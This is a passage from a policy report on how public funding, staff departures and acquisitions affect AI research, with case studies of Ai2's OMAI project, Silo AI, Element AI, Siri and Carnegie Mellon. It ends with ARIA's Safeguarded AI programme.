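These moves show that a public body or non-profit can attract senior people despite lower pay, at least for some kinds of work. All three specialised in AI safety, where independence from the companies is part of the job's appeal. Recruiting would probably be harder for a public programme to train frontier models, because it would have less computing power than the companies its recruits had left.

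Some people see movement in both directions as an advantage, because researchers carry knowledge that never appears in papers. Researchers who have trained a large model know which approaches failed, and can teach students or help a government ask better questions. Those who move to a company may persuade it to support open research, or help former colleagues get access to a model.

This argument is strongest for people who return. But they may still owe their former employer confidentiality, and detailed knowledge of a fast-moving field soon goes out of date. The decline in publishing is also an immediate loss, which returning researchers make up only if they share what they learned. Departures also differ in their effects, since a professor who leaves can affect the students left behind.

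*Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Chesterman and Loy, 2026) argues that universities should concentrate on judging the quality of research and acting as a counterweight to private interests, rather than try to match company laboratories. Returning researchers may be most useful at universities that take this approach, because experience inside a company would help with that work. However, a former employee who still owns the company's shares would have a conflict of interest when judging its models.

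## What causal studies of research funding show

To measure the effect of a grant or a professor's departure, researchers must estimate what would have happened without it. Comparing funded groups with unfunded ones gives a poor estimate, because funders try to pick the best applicants. Suppose strong groups publish ten papers a year and weak groups five, with or without a grant. If a funder funds the strong groups and rejects the weak ones, its grants will appear to double output even though they have no effect. Comparisons between fields have a similar problem, because governments and companies both tend to spend more on fields that look promising.

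Economists studying research funding look for events that were close to chance. If a funder ranks its applicants and has money for 20, the 20th and 21st are probably much alike. Across many such competitions, the grant is the most likely cause of any later difference between narrow winners and narrow losers. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design. They can also use a sudden budget cut if it was unrelated to the field's prospects. Professors' departures are weaker evidence, because professors choose when to leave and may go when their department is already in decline.

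### When federal money falls

Babina, He and colleagues (2020), in *The Color of Money*, studied what happens to university research when federal funding falls and private funding replaces some of it. The published version, *Cutting the Innovation Engine* (2023), uses grant records from 22 American universities for 2001 to 2017, linked to tax records, patents and biomedical papers.

The study used 61 cases in which a federal programme's funding fell by at least 40 percent in one year and later recovered. Each programme covered a narrow field, such as cardiovascular disease. Many of the cuts happened because an agency had favoured another programme that year, so they probably had little to do with the field's prospects. The study compared about 1,300 researchers who had depended on those programmes with 16,700 whose programmes never had a large cut. The ranges in the table are based on the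 study's standard errors.

| Outcome for the affected researchers | Estimated change | Approximate 95 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Federal funding | −28% | −36% to −19% |
| Total funding | −14% | −26% to −1% |
| Private funding, in fields that usually get some | +29% | −5% to +75% |
| Chance of working at a brand-new high-tech company | −80% | −100% to −13% |
| Chance of obtaining a patent in a given year | About doubled | +28% to +198% |
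| Number of publications | −15% | −27% to −4% |

The start-up and patent ranges are wide because both events are rare. In a normal year, only about three in 1,300 researchers would work at a new high-tech company. The evidence that start-ups fell is fairly good, but the 80 percent figure is very uncertain. The study also counts every researcher at such a company as an entrepreneur, though some may have been early employees.

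The research also became less open. Most of the lost papers were basic and highly cited, while the extra patents tended to get few citations. Companies owned more of the patents, and over 40 percent of the company-owned ones belonged to the company that had funded the research, compared with the 1.6 percent expected by chance. One company's contract with New York University's medical school gave the company all the results and let the university use them only for its own research and teaching. Federal grants usually leave universities and researchers free to use what they discover.

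Babina and colleagues think patenting rose and start-ups fell mainly because private funders claim the results. A loss of money alone would not explain the rise in patenting, and a shift towards applied work would not explain the fall in start-ups. Their explanation fits the evidence best, but private money's share of the average researcher's funding rose by only 3 percentage points. For that to double patenting, the change must have been concentrated among a few researchers who came to depend heavily on private sponsors. The data also count non-profit funders as private, so not all of the replacement money came from companies.

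This is the best available evidence that companies gain control of research results when public funding falls. It suggests that a cut matters even if companies replace every dollar. In 2004 DARPA cut its funding for university computer science from $214 million to $123 million, and the government cited rising corporate support as one reason.

Public funding did not keep the results under public control either. Larry Page and Sergey Brin developed Google's first ranking method at Stanford with federal money, and they could build a company on it partly because the government claimed no rights to it. Federal grants gave researchers more freedom to decide what to do with their work, and some chose to sell it.

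### When AI professors leave

Gofman and Jin (2022) asked in *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship* whether students founded fewer AI companies after AI professors left their university. They searched professional networking profiles and found 211 professors at North American universities who took company jobs or started companies from 2004 to 2018. Seventy of them kept a university post. (An earlier version of the study counted 221 professors.) The study also covers 504 AI company founders who graduated from 84 universities between 2010 and 2018.

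Gofman and Jin calculated what share of a university's AI professors had left in the years before each class graduated, and compared each university with itself over time. When departures of tenured professors four to six years before graduation were one standard deviation higher, nearly 5 percent fewer graduates founded AI companies. Their companies also raised 20 percent less early funding, or about $1.66 million each. Departures one to three years before graduation had no significant effect, and neither did departures of untenured professors.

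The effect on the number of founders is small in absolute terms, since 5 percent of 504 is about 25 people over nine years. The effect on funding is more substantial. Gofman and Jin conclude that the departures reduced what students could learn about AI, and they tested several other explanations:

- A university in general decline should also have produced fewer founders of other software companies, but it did not.
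- A weak local economy is unlikely to be the cause, because 87 percent of the AI founders started their companies in another city.
- The best students do not seem to have gone elsewhere, since the affected universities attracted as many doctoral students with prestigious AI fellowships as before.
- If professors had taken their best students with them, the most recent departures should have had the largest effect.

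The timing is harder to explain. Gofman and Jin suggest that students who overlapped with a departing professor still learned from them, while later arrivals did not. That explanation fits a two-year master's degree, but many doctoral students take five or six years and would have overlapped with a professor who left four years before they graduated. Yet the effect was stronger for people with master's degrees and doctorates than for those with only a bachelor's degree.

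The study is good but not decisive evidence that losing a senior professor weakens training. Its outcome measure is also narrow, because it does not count students who joined a public institute instead of founding a company. Departing professors accounted for a growing share of their universities' AI citations, from about 5 percent in 2005–2011 to almost 19 percent in 2018.

### Does public money displace private research?

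Goolsbee used earnings from a national household survey to test whether federal research spending mainly raises scientists' pay. Pay rose most in occupations close to defence work, such as physics and aeronautical engineering. Mining, civil, industrial and chemical engineers did not get such raises, according to *Rerouting the Pork Barrel*, a journalist's account of the study. This makes a general economic boom a less likely explanation, because a boom should have raised pay in all these groups. But governments often buy more weapons when they pay for more defence research, so some of the increase may have come from production work. The study had no near-random source of variation to separate the effect of research spending from that of weapons purchases.

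In a narrower test, Howell and Brown's *Do Cash Windfalls Affect Wages?* compares small American companies that narrowly won a government research grant with those that narrowly missed one. Winning raised average pay, but the gains went to existing employees, especially those with long service. This looks more like companies sharing a windfall with their staff than bidding for scarce researchers. The winning companies also hired more people, so not all the money went into higher pay.

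Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen (2025), in *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, found that public research funding increased private research spending, an effect called crowding in. They used data on industries in OECD countries and on individual French companies. Governments may support an industry because its research is already going well, so they used changes in defence research budgets, which depend more on wars and politics than on how well an industry's research is going. In the 2019 working paper, a 10 percent increase in government-funded research led to a 5 to 6 percent increase in privately funded research. A summary of the study by ITIF (2019), a technology policy think tank, gives 4.3 percent.

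These results conflict less than they seem to. If public money raises researchers' pay, companies may spend more without doing more research. For example, if private research spending rises 5 percent and researchers' pay rises 2 percent, the amount of research rises by about 3 percent, assuming salaries are the only cost. Moretti and colleagues also found that productivity increased, which higher pay alone would not produce. So public money probably raises both pay and the amount of research, and Goolsbee's estimate is a reason to lower estimates of the gains from research funding, but not to zero.

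Biomedicine provides stronger evidence against full crowding out. *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues, 2019) traced National Institutes of Health (NIH) grants to company patents. Each NIH institute funded applications in order of review score until its money ran out. By luck, some research areas had more applications just above the cut-off than just below it, and so received more money than expected. The study used these windfalls to estimate the effect of funding across 14,085 combinations of disease, scientific area and year.

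An extra $10 million in NIH funding led to 2.7 more company patents, or about one for every two or three grants. To allow for crowding out, Azoulay and colleagues counted all company patents in the affected area, including those that did not cite NIH-funded papers. If companies had merely dropped projects that NIH now paid for, this total would not have risen. Half of the patents resulting from NIH funding were for diseases other than the one the grant targeted, which supports Nelson's argument that nobody can predict where basic research will be useful.

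Universities also seem to attract more company money when they have more federal money. *The Domino Effects of Federal Research Funding* (Lanahan, Graddy-Reed and Feldman, 2016) found that a 1 percent increase in federal funding was associated with a 0.47 percent increase in company funding. This seems to contradict Babina and colleagues, who found that private funding rose when federal funding fell. Both findings could be right, because federal money can build a department over many years that companies want to support, while a researcher who suddenly loses a grant may turn to a company.

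All of these studies could miss benefits that reach other industries. Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023), in *The Returns to Government R&D*, studied the whole American economy using every significant postwar change in research appropriations at five major federal agencies. Increases in non-defence research led to more innovation and, in the long run, higher business productivity. Because these outcomes cover the whole economy, they already include any loss from crowding out.

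### Grants to small companies

Some public programmes pay start-ups to do research. In *Financing Innovation*, Howell (2017) compared companies ranked just above and just below the cut-off for small-business research grants from the US Department of Energy. An early grant roughly doubled a company's chance of later getting venture capital, from 10 to 19 percent in the 2014 version of the study. It also increased patenting and revenue. The effects were larger for companies short of cash, which agrees with Arrow's point that research is hard to finance because it is hard to insure.

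Larger grants at the next stage did much less, with no measurable effect except a small increase in patents, according to NBER's *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*. Almost 40 percent of early winners never applied for a larger grant, and Howell found signs that the companies that did apply were the weaker ones. A public programme that follows early grants with much larger ones may therefore support companies that private investors have passed over.

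Howell found that grants helped companies more through the money itself than by showing investors that experts approved of them. Santoleri et al. tested this directly in a European Union scheme that gave some companies a quality label without funding, and the label alone did not improve their performance.

The US Air Force ran some small-business competitions with tightly specified topics and others in which companies could propose their own ideas. Howell, Rathje and colleagues found in *Opening Up Military Innovation* that the open competitions led to more adoption of new technology, measured by later defence contracts. So a funder with practical aims can benefit from giving up some control over topics, though the researchers in this case worked for companies and hoped to win further business.

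Cohen et al. (2026) reviewed the evidence on small-business grants at several American agencies and concluded that the Department of Energy's awards also encourage other companies to innovate in related technologies.

These studies count private investment as success, so they are less useful for judging independence. A venture capital investment shows that a grant attracted private money, but it may also give the investor a say in what the company studies next. None of the studies recorded whether the companies kept working on the questions the government had paid them to answer.

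### How far the findings apply to AI

Most of this evidence comes from fields that differ from frontier AI in ways that affect the results.

| Study | Main field | Important difference in frontier AI | What probably carries over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Babina and colleagues | University science, with only biomedical papers counted | Companies also provide compute and model access | Private sponsors claim more of the results |
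| Gofman and Jin | AI | The departures predate the boom in language models | Losing senior professors weakens training |
| Goolsbee | Science and engineering, especially defence | Companies now have more influence on pay than government does | Sudden increases in spending raise pay |
| Azoulay and colleagues | Biomedicine | Companies can use results secretly, without patents | Basic research has unexpected uses |
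| Howell | Energy | Small grants cannot pay for frontier training | Early money helps companies that are short of cash |
| Moretti and colleagues | Defence and related industries | Companies outspend government many times over | Public research can draw in private research |

The estimate from defence research is the hardest to apply to AI, because it is a ratio of percentages. If 10 percent more public money brings in 5 percent more private money, each extra public dollar brings in half as many private dollars as the ratio of private to public spending. Where the two sectors spend the same, that is 50 cents. In American medical research in 2008, companies spent about twice as much as NIH, so it would be about one dollar. American private AI investment is 33 times federal non-defence spending on AI research, so each public dollar would bring in $16.50, which is hard to believe. Some of that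 investment does not pay for research, but even a ratio of 10 to 1 would give an implausible $5.

Public grants are now probably too small to raise or lower what the largest AI companies spend. They could still matter a great deal to particular companies or research topics. Company spending probably has a stronger effect on public programmes than the reverse, but of these studies only Gofman and Jin's measures such an effect.

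Small grants also buy less in frontier AI than in energy. The Department of Energy's early-stage grants, worth about $150,000 each in later years, would pay for 60,000 GPU-hours at $2.50 each. That is slightly less than the 69,000 needed to reach Epoch AI's threshold for a large-scale model, and far less than a frontier model needs. The grants could still support research on software, theory or open-weight models.

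The results also take a long time to appear. Azoulay and colleagues found that only 20 percent of NIH grants from the early 1980s led to research cited in a patent within ten years, though the lag later shortened. AI companies can adopt a published method within months but may never disclose doing so. A study that counted patents would then find little benefit from public AI research, even if every company used it.

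University findings should transfer better because computer science departments use the same federal grants as other departments and have similar contracts with companies. A researcher who loses public money and turns to a company is therefore likely to face similar demands. An AI company that lends chips may not ask to own the results, but it can reserve the chips for certain topics, as some NAIRR donors did with their gifts.

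None of these studies measures the effect of giving researchers compute. A shared computing programme could measure it by ranking applications and following the applicants just above and below the cut-off. The method works only if the programme sticks to its ranking, as NIH institutes did. NSF programme officers have more discretion, so two NSF applicants with similar reviews may differ in ways that only the officer knows about.

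The American grant cuts of 2025 offer another test, but officials chose many of the terminated grants by subject, so comparing them with surviving grants would be misleading. It would be fairer to compare researchers whose grants happened to expire in 2025, when new ones were harder to get, with similar researchers whose grants ran for two more years. After the earlier cuts that Babina and colleagues studied, patenting began to rise in the second year and publications fell in the second or third. If AI researchers respond at the same speed, the main effects of the 2025 cuts will start to appear in 2027.

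## Cases in which companies hired the staff or bought the firm

Studies of many grants or careers estimate average effects and cannot explain why a particular team left, but a case history can come closer. It puts events in order, which rules out some causes, and draws on contracts, announcements and the reasons given by the people involved. Those people may want to describe a departure kindly, so their explanations deserve most weight when dates or documents support them.

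In two of the five cases here, companies hired the staff, and in the other three they bought firms. Five cases are too few to show how common the pattern is. Journalists report mass departures but rarely teams that stay together, so the best-known cases probably make the danger look greater than it is.

### OMAI and the departures from Ai2

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) is a Seattle non-profit that Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen set up in 2014. Its main language models, Olmo, are fully open. In August 2025, NSF announced $75 million, and Nvidia another $77 million, for Ai2 to lead a project called Open Multimodal AI Infrastructure to Accelerate Science (OMAI). (Multimodal models handle images and other data as well as text.) NSF argued that the cost of powerful models had outgrown university budgets and was limiting what academics could study. According to a copy of the award at HigherGov,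 the project would spend five years building a series of open models and updating them with new scientific papers. In the long run, it would offer them to researchers at little or no cost.

OMAI is the public programme in this case. Most of Ai2's funding had come from Allen's estate, and the award was partly a way to broaden its support, as GeekWire reported.

Ai2 (2025) named Noah Smith, of both Ai2 and the University of Washington, as principal investigator, responsible to NSF for directing the research. Four co-principal investigators came from partner universities. One of them, Hanna Hajishirzi of the University of Washington, also co-led Olmo at Ai2.

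On 12 March 2026, Ai2 announced that its chief executive, Ali Farhadi, was leaving. Later that month GeekWire reported that Microsoft was hiring Farhadi and Hajishirzi, along with Ranjay Krishna, who had led Ai2's multimodal models, and the former chief operating officer, Sophie Lebrecht. The three researchers kept their professorships. By May, GeekWire had counted at least ten former Ai2 staff at Microsoft. They made up about 5 percent of Ai2's staff but included the core of the Olmo team.

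All ten joined a group that Microsoft had formed in November 2025 to build its own frontier models. Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025) linked the group to Microsoft's renegotiated deal with OpenAI, the company it had relied on for such models. Microsoft therefore needed people who had trained large models from scratch, and Ai2 had a team that could do it cheaply.

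### Why they left

Bill Hilf, who chairs Ai2's board, attributed Farhadi's departure to cost. Farhadi wanted to work on the largest models, and Hilf told GeekWire that it was "really hard to do extreme-scale model work inside of a nonprofit". OMAI's budget supports his explanation. It is $152 million over five years, or about $30 million a year. If Ai2 spent the full amount on chips at once, it could buy about 2 percent of the hardware in Colossus, xAI's supercomputer.

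The other explanation is that Ai2's main philanthropic funder had changed its priorities. That funder is now the Fund for Science and Technology, a $3.1 billion foundation that Allen had planned for in his instructions and that opened publicly in August 2025. People with knowledge of the situation told GeekWire that the foundation was moving from funding Ai2's overall annual budget to funding specific proposals, and that it preferred practical applications to open general-purpose models. A foundation spokesperson replied that Ai2's "work and mission remain the same" and that the foundation was still developing its strategies.

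GeekWire's sources were anonymous, but Nathan Lambert, who worked on training the Olmo models, gave an account that agrees with theirs. In Interconnects' *Farewell Ai2*, Lambert recalled that after Ai2 released Olmo 3 in November 2025, changes were clearly coming and no big project of Lambert's own got started.

Hilf said that he and Farhadi had been discussing the change for about six months, so they must have begun around September 2025. That was a month after the NSF award and the foundation's public launch, and two months before Microsoft formed its new group. An offer from that group therefore cannot have first made Farhadi think of leaving, although it may well have determined where Farhadi went and how many colleagues followed.

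The two explanations fit together, since a foundation that sees a non-profit falling behind on the largest models has good reason to steer it towards applications. Both would lead the people who build models to leave and the others to stay, which is roughly what happened. Lambert also left, but to keep working on open models outside the big companies, which suggests the changes at Ai2 were enough to make some people leave even without a job at Microsoft. Pay probably mattered too. Lambert wrote of coming very close to taking an industry job, and of colleagues who had once wanted to be professors but now felt they had to chase money.

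### What Ai2 did next

Smith stayed as principal investigator. Ai2's *Open by design* (7 May 2026) announced that a new cluster of Nvidia chips for OMAI was running. Iz Beltagy, a member of the original Olmo team, had come back as a research lead.

Releases continued too, though their subjects changed. In a May interview published by Ai2 (2026), interim chief executive Peter Clark listed the science of AI models as a priority alongside scientific discovery, robotics and the environment. From April to November, the headlines in Ai2's *Newsletter archive* covered a web-browsing agent, robots, a hospital partnership and climate modelling, and none mentioned a successor to Olmo 3. Bishop (2026) reported in *Ai2 gets $5M from Google* that Google was giving Ai2 about $5 million and $1.8 million in cloud credits to turn one of Google's weather models into an open tool for climate projections.

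At the end of November, Ai2 began a week of four releases. Its *Introducing Olmicro* and *Introducing DR Tulu 2* describe the first two, which can be compared with the models in its *Olmo 3* from a year earlier. Ai2 said the other two were a web agent and a multimodal model.

| | Olmo 3 | Olmicro | DR Tulu 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release date | 20 November 2025 | 30 November 2026 | 1 December 2026 |
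| Parameters | 7 and 32 billion | Five sizes, 275 million to 2.7 billion | 4 billion |
| Purpose | General models close to the best open-weight ones of their size | Studying how language models learn | Answering research questions through repeated searches |
| What Ai2 published | Models, data, code and checkpoints | The same, including 1,707 checkpoints | Model, method, training code and simulated search environments |

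(A checkpoint is a copy of a model saved partway through training.)

The largest Olmicro model is about a twelfth the size of the largest Olmo 3 model. Ai2 trained the smaller model on 5.27 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, this took about 8.5 × 10²² operations, just under Epoch AI's threshold for a large-scale model. The largest Olmo 3 model, trained on about six trillion tokens, would have needed about thirteen times as much computing.

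Ai2 seems to have had enough hardware to train a larger model than Olmicro. It trained the largest Olmicro model in about a week on 128 Nvidia B300 chips, the kind in the OMAI cluster. At the same efficiency, those chips could repeat the main Olmo 3 training run in about three months. Ai2 may therefore have kept the models small by choice, or because it lacked the people to train a large one.

Ai2 had good reasons to choose small models deliberately. Researchers had asked it for small models they could study on modest hardware, and Olmicro updates Pythia, the 2023 model family that includes the model Khandelwal and colleagues trained on four GPUs. The smallest Olmicro model takes a day to pretrain on eight chips. Ai2 could also still be preparing a larger model. It released Olmo 2 in November 2024 and Olmo 3 a year later, so a successor would not yet be very late.

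Although small, DR Tulu 2 set a new record for open research agents on nine of ten tests, and beat an agent built on an Nvidia model with 120 billion parameters by more than eight points on average. Ai2 also made the training less dependent on companies. Such agents normally practise on the live web through commercial search services, which cost $4,548 in Ai2's comparison. Ai2 instead collected web pages in advance and served them from its own machines, which cost $17.52.

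### Did Microsoft absorb OMAI?

Microsoft did not gain control of OMAI's agenda. Smith still directs the research, and NSF must approve any change to the project's objectives. Nvidia paid for slightly more than half the project and makes the chips in its cluster, so OMAI depends on Nvidia more than on any other company. Ai2's move towards applied work outside OMAI matches the foundation's preferences much better than Microsoft's, since Microsoft wanted the staff who build models.

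Ai2 can clearly still train small and specialised models, but it has not yet shown that it can produce another large general model without most of the people who made the last one. Lambert thinks fully open methods for the later stages of training are about as far behind companies' methods as they have ever been, and that the gap is growing. The departures are probably one of several causes.

Ai2's results are still public. In July 2026, four months after the first departures, Ai2's *Who gets to understand AI?* described several outside projects. In one, Arb Research and several universities used Olmo 3's training data and checkpoints to show that paraphrased test questions in the data can make a model's progress look greater than it is. Microsoft could already use all of Ai2's published work for free, so its gain from the hiring was the staff's experience and future work.

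Some of these people would probably have left even if Microsoft had not hired them, given the cost of large models and the change in funding. Other companies were hiring researchers with the same skills. But they might have gone to different places and left more gradually, which would have given OMAI more time to train replacements. Microsoft absorbed part of the project's staff, but OMAI has so far kept its direction and continued to release its results openly.

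### Buying the firm: Silo AI and Element AI

A company that buys a firm gets the whole team at once, along with any code and contracts. Silo AI, founded in Helsinki in 2017, made most of its money building AI systems for other companies. It also trained open-weight language models on LUMI, a supercomputer in northern Finland funded by the European Union and a group of European countries. With researchers at the University of Turku, it built Poro, a 34-billion-parameter model for Finnish, English and computer code, and then began the Viking models for the Nordic languages.

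AMD, the American chip maker, announced in July 2024 that it would buy Silo AI for about $665 million. Few teams outside the United States had trained large language models on thousands of AMD chips. Silo AI had learned to do so on LUMI, a public supercomputer that uses them. AMD needed that experience because its software was less mature than Nvidia's, and it mentioned Silo AI's work on AMD hardware when it announced the purchase.

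Poro stayed public because Silo AI had released it under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell a model. A later owner cannot withdraw that permission from people who already have a copy. Silo AI had also published checkpoints during training. LUMI remained publicly owned, and the Turku researchers stayed at their university.

The work continued under AMD, but the method changed. In 2025, AMD's Silo AI team and the Turku group released Poro 2, which they made by training Meta's Llama 3.1 models further on Finnish and other text. This took far less computing than starting from scratch and produced a more capable model. But Meta has not published Llama's original training data, and Llama's licence sets conditions that Apache 2.0 does not. The change of method may have had little to do with AMD, because many independent groups also switched to adapting strong open-weight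 models.

Governments invested in Element AI, a private company in Montreal. Yoshua Bengio, whose early work CIFAR had helped to fund, co-founded it in 2016, and many hoped it would turn Canada's strength in AI research into a large Canadian business. Quebec's government and its public pension fund manager joined a C$200 million funding round in 2019. The company struggled to turn its research into products that sold. In November 2020, the American software company ServiceNow agreed to buy it. The Globe and Mail reported a price of US$230 million, less than the US$257 million Element AI had raised.

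ServiceNow wanted Element AI's researchers and technology, and wound down most of the firm's customer work. It kept a research laboratory in Montreal, which later led BigCode, an open project, with the AI company Hugging Face. In 2023, BigCode released StarCoder, a model for writing software, and its training data. A company can therefore continue open research after buying a firm, as long as openness suits its business. Bengio's publicly funded institute, Mila, was a separate organisation and remained independent.

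Element AI is a weak example of absorption, although Canada lost a company it had hoped would grow. The firm was already commercial when public investors bought shares in it, and those shares gave them a claim on its value but no say in its research.

### Two older cases: Siri and Uber

In 2003, DARPA began funding a software assistant called CALO that would learn from its user and help with office work. SRI International, a non-profit research institute in California, led the project, which cost roughly $150 million over five years and involved about 300 researchers at more than 20 institutions. In 2007, SRI set up a company called Siri to build a consumer assistant. Adam Cheyer, one of Siri's founders, had been a chief architect of CALO. Siri released an iPhone app in February 2010, and Apple bought the company two months later.

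Siri had planned versions for other makers' phones, but Apple dropped them and built the assistant into the iPhone in 2011. CALO's published research stayed available, and the US Army used some of its technology in a command system. The public project had finished its planned work before the sale, so Apple could not take over its agenda. The main public loss was narrower access to the product, but millions of people got a working assistant that DARPA would never have sold them.

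Uber's hiring from Carnegie Mellon did more harm to ongoing public research. The university's National Robotics Engineering Center, founded in the 1990s with NASA money, built robots under contract for the military and for companies. In February 2015, Uber and Carnegie Mellon announced a partnership on self-driving cars. By May, according to The Wall Street Journal, Uber had hired about 40 of the centre's people, including six principal investigators. In September, Uber gave the university $5.5 million for a professorship and fellowships, which could help train future researchers but did not replace experienced engineers on current contracts.

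The centre recruited again and survived. Uber sold its self-driving division to the start-up Aurora in 2020 without having brought a driverless service to market. Former Carnegie Mellon researchers had co-founded Aurora, which began driverless truck deliveries in Texas in 2025, so the skills did eventually lead to a product, but at another company and ten years after Uber's hiring.

The four questions give different answers for these cases.

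| Case | Who set the agenda afterwards? | Who could continue the work? | Who could use the results? | What would probably have happened otherwise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silo AI | AMD, with Turku free to pursue its own research | AMD, and Turku with public computers | Anyone, for the first Poro | Silo AI would have needed another source of money for larger models |
| Element AI | ServiceNow | ServiceNow's Montreal laboratory | Anyone for published research, ServiceNow for products | The company might have shrunk or found another buyer |
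| Siri | Apple | Apple, with SRI free to start other projects | Anyone for CALO's papers, Apple's customers for the assistant | Siri might have reached other phones |
| Carnegie Mellon | Uber for those who left, the university for its centre | Both, after the centre had recruited again | Anyone for earlier papers, Uber for later work | Other car projects might have hired some of the staff, more slowly |

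The answers in the last column are guesses. The evidence of a real loss is strongest for Carnegie Mellon, because the hiring disrupted projects that clients were still paying for and happened within a few months. The sale of Silo AI did the least damage to public research, because the company's partner, the computer it used and the models it had published were all outside the company.

### Key-person terms

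A key-person clause requires a recipient to tell the funder, or get its consent, when a named person leaves. American research grants already have a version of this. The federal rule, eCFR's *Revision of budget and program plans*, requires a recipient to get written approval to change anyone the award identifies by name or position as key personnel. The recipient also needs approval if the principal investigator withdraws for more than three months or cuts the time spent on the project by 25 percent.

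NSF's *Award Administration* applies similar rules to co-principal investigators. The recipient should notify NSF at least 30 days before a co-principal investigator withdraws, or as soon as it can, and may nominate a substitute. If NSF rejects the substitute, it may suspend or end the award. NSF may also let an award move with a principal investigator to a new employer if both employers agree.

These rules gave NSF little power over the departures from Ai2. Hajishirzi was on the project through the University of Washington, where she remained a professor, so joining Microsoft did not automatically remove her. NSF would have to consent if she cut her time on OMAI by a quarter, for example from two months a year to six weeks. Ai2's project page, *NSF OMAI*, lists five investigators and two managers, and Hajishirzi is the only one of the ten Microsoft recruits among them. The page does not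 list the engineers who knew how to run the training.

A funder could identify more posts as key, such as the leads for training data and for each stage of training. It would then learn earlier that a team was breaking up, and could insist that the recipient fill those posts. But no such clause can make people stay, and the main penalty falls on the people who do stay. *Research Infrastructure*, NSF's record of the award, shows that the agency had committed $18.1 million of its $75 million. It could in principle withhold much of the rest, but that would penalise Smith's team because Microsoft had hired people away from it.

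A fund for keeping staff might work better, though it would be expensive. Closing the $222,000 gap between an average professor's pay and a company researcher's for ten people would cost $2.2 million a year, or 7 percent of OMAI's annual budget. The gap between the best-paid 1 percent in each sector is about $1.5 million, and closing that for ten people would take half the budget. Ai2 probably pays more than a university, so the cost could be lower, but for the leaders of a successful model project the gap is likely to be closer to $1.5 million than to $222,000.

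### Open release during the project

Funders have more control over what happens to research results than over where researchers go to work. If a recipient must publish its data, code and checkpoints as it produces them, a company that later hires the team cannot take that work out of public use. Ai2 already publishes its work this way, and Silo AI did so with Poro.

Publishing only a finished model would preserve much less of a team's work. Ai2 estimates that in some cases 82 percent of a training effort goes into exploratory work, including experiments that never become part of the final model. If a team leaves halfway through a project and has published nothing, its successors may have to repeat many of those experiments. NSF's *Modifications and Supplemental Financial & Administrative Terms and Conditions* (2026), which covers infrastructure projects like OMAI, requires a recipient whose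 award ends early to supply a summary of progress and itemised costs within 120 days. A new team could do far more with the latest checkpoint and the code that produced it than with those records.

Frequent publication takes staff time and helps rival companies. With very capable models, it might also create safety risks, so a funder may want to review some releases first. These drawbacks are modest for models like Olmo, which are well behind the frontier.

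NSF's control over a project's objectives also protects openness. OMAI's award describes open models, so Ai2 could not keep them closed without NSF's approval, even if another funder or a new chief executive wanted it to. That control does not protect the models' size, because NSF encourages investigators to change their methods when they find a more promising approach, and Ai2 could reasonably describe a move from 32 billion parameters to 2.7 billion as such a change.

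### Conditions on a change of ownership

Ai2 is a non-profit and has no shares to buy, but companies can buy the firms that come out of it. In 2020 Apple bought one such firm, Xnor.ai, which Farhadi had co-founded. Farhadi then worked at Apple before returning to run Ai2.

For a company such as Silo AI, the funder could attach conditions to the grant or computer time. It could require notice of a sale, cancel any unused computer time, or let a public partner take over the unfinished model with all its code. NSF already requires its permission before a recipient transfers part of an award to another organisation. That rule may not cover a purchase of shares, because the company that holds the award remains the same legal entity after the sale, so a useful clause would refer to a change of control.

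Stronger conditions could require the new owner to repay the public support or to keep later versions open. These conditions would make the firm less attractive to buyers, and so to investors who fund its growth in the hope of a sale. A small company might then refuse public support or fail to raise enough money to finish its work. The right to take over an unfinished model burdens a buyer much less than a promise about every future model, and it protects the work the public has paid for.

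The funder must also be willing to use the clause. The US government has never used its march-in rights, and they would have helped little with Siri, because Apple was actively developing the product that the public lost access to. Terms that apply automatically are more dependable. The Apache 2.0 licence protected Poro when AMD bought Silo AI, without any official having to act.

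## Cases in which a programme was overtaken or redirected

A public programme can be overtaken or redirected even if nobody leaves, because companies may reach its goal first or the government may decide to fund something else. Three British programmes changed course in these ways between 2023 and 2026: ARIA's Safeguarded AI, the Foundation Model Taskforce and the Alan Turing Institute. The effects can be followed for longer in protein research, where a company solved one of the field's central problems six years ago, after decades of public funding.

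### ARIA's original plan

David Dalrymple, the first director of Safeguarded AI, wanted to make advanced AI safe enough for jobs such as running a power grid. Testing could not do this, as Dalrymple (2024) argued in *Safeguarded AI*, because a test covers only the questions its designers thought to ask. Dalrymple wanted a mathematical guarantee instead. For every starting condition C in a defined set, someone would have to prove that

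P(unsafe outcome | C) ≤ p

where p is the highest risk that people have agreed to accept.

ARIA planned to provide such guarantees with a "gatekeeper", which would let an AI act only within proven limits. For a power grid, engineers with AI assistants would first write a mathematical model of the grid and set a limit on a risk such as the chance of a blackout. A powerful AI in a secure environment would then design a control system and look for a proof that it stayed within the limit. A small, separate program would check the proof. The grid's operator would need to trust the model of the grid, but not the AI that designed the control system, so experts had to be able to read and correct the model.

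ARIA divided the £59 million programme into three technical areas.

| Area | Work | Planned funding |
|---|---|---|
| Tooling | A language for models and proofs, and software to store and check them | Theory projects, plus £14.2 million for three to six software teams |
| Machine learning | Adapting frontier models to write the models, find the proofs and train the control systems | £18 million for one organisation |
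| Applications | Trying the method in fields such as energy, telecommunications and healthcare | Small projects at first, with two to four fields going on to a full product |

The figure for the software teams comes from Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* (2025). Nine teams were working on applications by April 2025, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025).

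ARIA's call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2025), set strict conditions for the machine-learning award, which was almost a third of the budget. Only a British non-profit could receive the money. AI companies and universities could take part by creating an affiliated non-profit with its own board, but could not do the work themselves, because ARIA did not expect them to meet its standards of governance and security. Applicants had to explain how they would keep the organisation's mission from changing and its inventions from passing to someone else. They also had to find at least £3.6 million from other sources. ARIA set aside £1 million for up to five teams to spend three and a half months on these plans, and warned that it might not give the award to any of them.

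This organisation would have been unusually well protected against a buyout or an exclusive licence. It would still have depended on companies' models, because its work began with copying a frontier model and training it further. Spent entirely on computing, the £18 million would have bought about 9.4 million GPU-hours, at $1.30 to the pound and $2.50 per GPU-hour. A frontier training run in 2026 probably needs at least 100 million.

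### Why ARIA stopped the selection

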